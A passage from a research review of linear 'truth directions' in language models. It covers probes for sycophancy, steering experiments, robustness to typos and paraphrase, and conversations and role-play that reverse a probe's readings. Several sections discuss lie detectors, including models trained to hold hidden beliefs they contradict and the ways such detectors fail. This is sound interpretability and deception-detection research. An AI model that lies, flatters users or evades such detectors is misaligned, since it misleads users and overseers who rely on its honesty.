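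This also works for more domains. If no domain's truth direction tᵢ is a linear combination of the others, we can find weights w for which w·tᵢ = 1 in every domain. Other variation in the activations could still drown out the signal, so a single set of weights won't necessarily work for all the domains, but with a handful of domains and thousands of coordinates there are many to choose from. Transfer to a domain that was absent from training is better evidence of a shared feature. Such transfer occurs among the five kinds of truth but not to sycophantic lying.

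Ying and colleagues looked for shared and domain-specific truth directions by removing directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from every activation vector, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five directions, at right angles to one another, that all worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. After deleting these five and others shared by several domains, they trained a probe on each domain separately. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist.

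The true and false vectors were again separable but didn't form separate clusters. When the researchers plotted the vectors along the leading principal components, true and false points were mixed together for the four kinds of factual truth and for sycophantic answers.

### Chat training moves sycophancy away

To find out where the gap between sycophancy and ordinary truth comes from, Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants. They left out ethical statements and trained probes on the other four kinds. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B.

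The directions also became less similar after chat training. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, similarity changed only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on the probes' weights, so the result depends somewhat on the method.

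### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what a model considers likely. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the model's activations at one layer and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

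Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. On the questions where the model was already most confident, the domain-specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11.

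These effects are small, but their sign is evidence against the idea that models use one general truth direction to decide what to say. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. As in the geography and arithmetic example, such a mixture would be useful for detecting falsehoods even though the model would not use it to produce answers.

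The test may also have favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and all the questions were factual. The sycophancy direction was specific too, but it did even more harm than the general one. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, a truth direction strongly affected whether the model labelled statements TRUE or FALSE, but labelling a statement is a different task from recalling an answer.

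### Directions that follow something else

A direction can work in many domains and still not follow truth, if something else goes with truth in all of them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a paper that Bürger co-wrote, built three tests in which the alternative points the opposite way from truth:

| Alternative to truth | How the test separates them |
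|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt has examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely one |
| A character's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]" |

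They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, and each failed at least one of three tests. They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three. This supports their view that the failures come more from the training data than from using a linear probe. But they chose the tests and designed the new probe themselves, so other tests might reveal weaknesses in it.

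*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that, across 31 models, activation-based detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts led the models to lie. Their performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. On those models, only a detector that used the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to check which beliefs the models held.

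### Cones of directions

If several directions can change a model's answers, combinations of them might work too. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of directions at right angles to one another in which every mixture has the same effect. Given directions b₁ to bₖ, the *cone* contains all the sums

λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

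With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them.

The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. An algorithm searched for directions that changed "No" to "Yes" when added to the activations for a false statement, and "Yes" to "No" when removed from the activations for a true statement. It also penalised changes to the model's responses on unrelated tasks. Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often removing one made the model give a wrong answer it hadn't given before.

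| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, five-dimensional cones still worked almost every time. They worked less reliably in the smaller models, though the results for Qwen2.5-3B rose and fell without a clear pattern.

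The results show that many different directions can control these answers, but not that the directions represent truth. A direction that only made the model more likely to say "Yes" would also turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. To rule this out, the researchers could ask the model whether each statement is false, so that "No" becomes the right answer for a true statement. A direction for truth and a direction for "Yes" would then have opposite effects.

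### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe puts every statement on one side of its boundary, even statements with no truth value. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of these statements in sixteen models. *Synthetic* statements use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". *Fictional* statements use names that the models have probably met in stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

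They compared the activation vectors of whole groups using the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, we'd have to move the numbers in one group to match the numbers in the other. The table gives each group's distance from true statements, averaged over the models.

| Group | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
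| Synthetic | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Random vectors with a similar spread | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

False statements were the closest group to true ones in all three subjects. Fictional statements were four to ten times as far away, so whether a statement was fictional affected the activations much more than whether it was true. These distances are between groups, so they don't show which individual statements are neighbours, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that truth is the main division in activation space.

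Ying and colleagues' probes still worked on fictional truths, and the two results are compatible. If we moved all four Paris statements 100 units along a third axis, they would be far from the originals, but we could still rank them correctly along the same direction.

Dies and colleagues then changed the definition of "true". They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with one extra group counted as true. Counting synthetic statements as true changed 4.8% of the probe's predictions for cities, 12.2% for medical uses and 40.6% for word definitions. Counting fictional statements as true instead changed 1.1%, 1.3% and 8.2%.

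The researchers take this as a sign that a model's representation of truth is least stable for unfamiliar statements that sound factual. The activation vectors stayed the same throughout, so only the position of the best boundary changed. The 40.6% figure probably overstates the problem. There were about 3,500 synthetic word definitions and only about 2,500 true ones, so after the change, most of the statements that the probe had to call true were about invented words.

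### Facts a small model doesn't know

Invented names are an extreme case of missing knowledge, but small models also lack many real facts. If a model has no information about whether certain statements are true, we shouldn't expect its activation vectors to separate the true ones from the false ones.

Vicidomini tested this with pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". A single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete, and 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection with many obscure facts. The model could complete only 32% of a sample of 200 CounterFact facts. A probe that could use every dimension scored 0.989 on the common facts and 0.854 on CounterFact, so using more directions didn't make up for the missing knowledge.

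True and false statements from CounterFact formed overlapping clouds. The distance between the clouds' centres was 0.55 times their spread. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the ratio was 0.51. The points changed gradually from false to true along one direction rather than forming two distinct clusters.

The common facts and the CounterFact facts also differ in topic and wording, so this comparison alone doesn't show that knowledge makes the difference. A comparison of related models on the same CounterFact pairs is more useful:

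| Model | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained to follow instructions | 40% | 0.844 |

The Coder model, which specialises in programming, has as many parameters as the other 3B models, but it completed about as many of these facts as the 1.5B model, and its AUROC matches that model's. This suggests that, among these models, AUROC depends more on how many facts a model has learned than on its size. Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit this pattern. Its instruction-trained version completed slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% compared with 36%) but had a much higher AUROC (0.876 compared with 0.777). Instruction training can therefore make truth easier to read along one direction without adding facts, at least as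 this test counts them.

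## Rewording a statement or changing the conversation around it

Even when a model has learned a fact, how well its activations separate true statements from false ones may depend on a statement's wording or on what came before it. A true statement is still true when it is misspelled, and Paris is in France no matter who asks. If the position of an activation vector reflects truth, neither a misspelling nor a different questioner should move a statement across the boundary between true and false.

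### Typos, odd word order and translation

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well ten language models still separate true from false after the text of four benchmarks is altered. The models come from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and have 1 to 70 billion parameters. One benchmark, True-False, is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) contain questions, so the researchers joined each question to one of its possible answers.

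| Change | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Typos | Changed, removed or inserted one to five characters |
| Punctuation noise | Inserted a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters |
| "Yoda" word order | Rearranged clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Translation | Translated the text into French or Spanish |
| Negation | Negated the sentence, which turns a true statement into a false one and the reverse |

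In earlier tests of this kind, researchers trained a probe on ordinary statements and tried it on altered ones. A probe that fails such a test may simply not transfer, as in the geography and arithmetic example. Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each altered version of a benchmark and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If the new probe also fails, the activation vectors themselves are probably harder to separate.

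One method is a linear probe, and another is a small neural network, which can also learn curved boundaries. A third, P(True), uses the model's own answer. After seeing six examples, the model labels a statement (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

### Perplexity and the decline in AUROC

To compare such different changes on one scale, the researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model. *Perplexity* is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text with N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

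exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 20. OLMo's training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check whether perplexity reflects familiarity. Versions of True-False whose phrases were rarer in that data tended to have higher perplexity (a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and phrase counts).

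On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship and measured robustness by its slope, with a more negative slope meaning a faster decline.

| Model and method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
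| Llama 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama 70B, P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor, so we can't read the loss of AUROC directly from them. Comparing slopes between models is also risky. If the same typos raise one model's perplexity half as much as another's, and both lose the same amount of AUROC, the first model's slope may be twice as steep. The probe slopes for the 70B model therefore don't show that it is the most fragile. Comparing two methods on the same model and benchmark is safer, because the perplexities are the same for both.

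Two of the changes didn't follow the general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Translation lowered the probes' AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes. This suggests that when probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in earlier studies, the model still had the information but the probes didn't transfer.

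### Fragile knowledge, or a text that is hard to read?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle and tied to familiar wording. A simpler explanation is that the changes made some statements unintelligible. Five wrong characters can make a city's name unrecognisable, and translation software makes mistakes. In Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) declined about as fast as the linear probe on two benchmarks and faster on the other two, as we'd expect if the text had become harder to interpret.

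The researchers repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their original form. AUROC started higher but fell at about the same rate. Answering the original question correctly therefore didn't prevent the decline, but the model may still have been unable to interpret the altered question. A better check would be to ask the model to restore the original sentence. If it could do so while a probe still failed, an inability to interpret the altered text would be a much less likely explanation.

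The probes may also have had too little data. They had as many examples after the changes as before, so a shortage alone can't explain the decline. But random typos add variation unrelated to truth, and a probe may need more examples to learn to ignore it. The 70B results suggest this, because the linear probe's slope was 1.6 to 3.6 times as steep as P(True)'s, meaning the model's answers degraded less than the probe's. Information that affects the answer has to pass through the activations, although the examples in the P(True) prompt may have helped the model use it.

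Alternatively, the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer. They chose the best layer for each model using the unaltered text, but a model might need more layers to process a misspelled word, in which case true and false statements would separate in a later layer. The cause of this well-established decline in AUROC is still unknown, but training probes at every layer, on increasing numbers of altered statements, would test both explanations.

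The same caution applies to their comparison of MMLU subjects, in which familiar subjects were not more robust. High-school US history had a low perplexity (6.3) and a steep slope (−1.80), while electrical engineering had a high perplexity (19.3) and a slope of only −0.20. But the history items averaged 215 words and the engineering items 19, and engineering started with an AUROC of 0.64, which left little room to fall before reaching chance (0.5).

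### Natural paraphrases

Typos and stray commas are convenient for testing because software can add them without changing a sentence's meaning. Natural paraphrases would be more informative, but the evidence on them conflicts.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to other questions. However, the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before an unchanged answer.

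*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a much worse result with stronger rewording. The researchers trained five models on wrong answers, then found a direction that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly. When they replaced words in the questions, changed the sentence structure or translated them into another language and back, the direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They didn't fit a new direction to the paraphrases, so the information may have moved to a different one. Training on wrong answers may also have created a direction tied to particular wording, which ordinary models might lack.

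### Replaying a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a statement's wording the same and changed the conversation before it. Their main model was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained to follow instructions.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They measured the residual stream at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them compare the vectors for both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. A linear probe trained on generic questions gave them a factuality direction. To see how well the direction separated right from wrong answers, they computed a margin:

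margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5. If the two scores trade places, it adds −5.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The direction may therefore have represented the answer the model was expected to give rather than the correct one. To find a direction that didn't depend on which answer was expected, they trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day instructions.

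They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. For example, "Yes" scored lower than "No" on questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) before the conversation about consciousness, but higher after it.

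The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the share that matched the researchers' labels.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

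The labels for consciousness are open to dispute, which is partly why the researchers added the chakras conversation.

### What made the answers change places

The reversal also happened when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it wasn't caused by using replies that another model had written. When the script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn Gemma was taking. Reading about an idea mattered much less than appearing to have argued for it. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model had only a moderate one.

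At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions part of the way back towards the right answers. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, even though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, possibly because it is worse at following a long conversation. Qwen3-14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but the researchers couldn't use it for the other tests because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation beforehand. In Gemma 27B, the reversal appeared in every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model.

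Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method, was even less stable. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept only the 70 runs that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions without a conversation. After a long conversation, the probes from those runs often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

The researchers interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. They also note that they tested few conversations, and that asking a question might change the role the model is playing. Because they measured after the answer appeared, they couldn't test whether those vectors cause the model's answers. In a separate experiment, they changed the activations just before the answer. A direction that normally pushed the model towards "Yes" pushed it towards "No" after the chakras conversation, but not after the one about consciousness.

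### How context turns and stretches the vector

A probe's margin records movement along one direction only. *How Context Shapes Truth* gives a fuller picture by measuring the whole vector from false to true, with and without a relevant passage of text. For each statement, a model had to write a reply supporting it and a reply refuting it, one of which was true and the other false. The researchers took the activation vector just before each reply and subtracted:

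v = h(true reply) − h(false reply)

They did this once without the passage and once with it, then measured the angle θ between the two results and the ratio of their lengths. The four models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and the passages included fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills.

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers, pointed in much more similar directions in the middle layers, and then either stayed that way or moved apart again. They never pointed in exactly the same direction. In the last layer, the vector with the passage was on average 0.85 to 1.34 times as long as the vector without it, depending on the model and dataset, and this ratio was usually above 1.

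A longer vector doesn't guarantee that an old probe will work better. If the probe points along the original vector, the gap it measures between true and false is multiplied by

(new length / old length) × cos θ

With a length ratio of 1.2 and an angle of 60°, the true and false replies are 20% farther apart in activation space, but the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its original size, so a fixed probe gets worse at separating them. The gap becomes negative only if the angle is more than 90°.

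Much of the turning has nothing to do with what the passage says, since random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs and passages meant for other statements also turned the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a passage that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector between 13° and 22° more than these controls did. A passage that agreed with it turned the vector between 10° less and 2.5° more than the controls. Contradiction had a smaller effect on the angle in the two smallest models, where relevance showed up more in the vector's length. Neither the angle nor the length consistently predicted how the model's output probabilities changed.

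### Truth within the conversation, or something else

The reversals may occur because the direction represents what is true within the conversation, so that "I am conscious" counts as true while the model is playing a conscious character. Or the direction may always have represented something that usually accompanies truth, such as the answer the model is expected to give, rather than truth itself.

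Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found some evidence that the direction represents what holds in context. They gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by a claim, such as that the children are wet. The premise affected the claim's position along the truth direction. Moving the premise's vector along that direction also affected the claim, so the direction seems to play a part in the inference. But irrelevant premises often moved the claim too, which shouldn't happen if the direction tracks only what follows from the context.

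The opposite-day result suggests that the original direction followed the expected answer, because the instructions changed how the model should reply without changing any facts. This explanation is less convincing for the direction that Lampinen and colleagues trained to withstand opposite day. That direction still reversed after the conversations, but only for questions about the topics discussed. The model's answers to those questions also changed, so the direction could still be following whichever answer suits the current role.

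Role-play doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They used false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A prompt made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but changed its truth scores little. Scores dropped less for the beliefs of the period than for the other false statements, so the character did have some influence.

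Further training on a character's answers also changed little. It raised the score of the old beliefs by 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training that made the model broadly harmful raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

The results probably differ partly because a prompt about Darwin only describes a character, whereas the replayed conversations had the model assert the disputed claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen's group measured the model's own answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored statements as the model's own. They warn that their probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

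The best evidence that a model can keep the facts separate from its role comes from von Klinski and colleagues. They collected answers from three models acting as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, a detector based on the question "Did you lie?" fell from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328. Their own linear probe, which had passed three tests to rule out explanations other than truth, scored 0.976.

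So at least some probes fail under role-play because they use the wrong direction, while another direction still separates true answers from false ones. This doesn't settle what happened in the replayed conversations, since von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions after a short prompt. Their probe may also detect what the ordinary assistant would say rather than what is true, because they kept only questions the assistant answered correctly. A useful next test would be to run their probe on the chakras conversation. If it still ranked the right answers higher, the reversal would be specific to the direction Lampinen and colleagues chose. If its ranking also reversed, the conversation would have changed something that a short character prompt does not.
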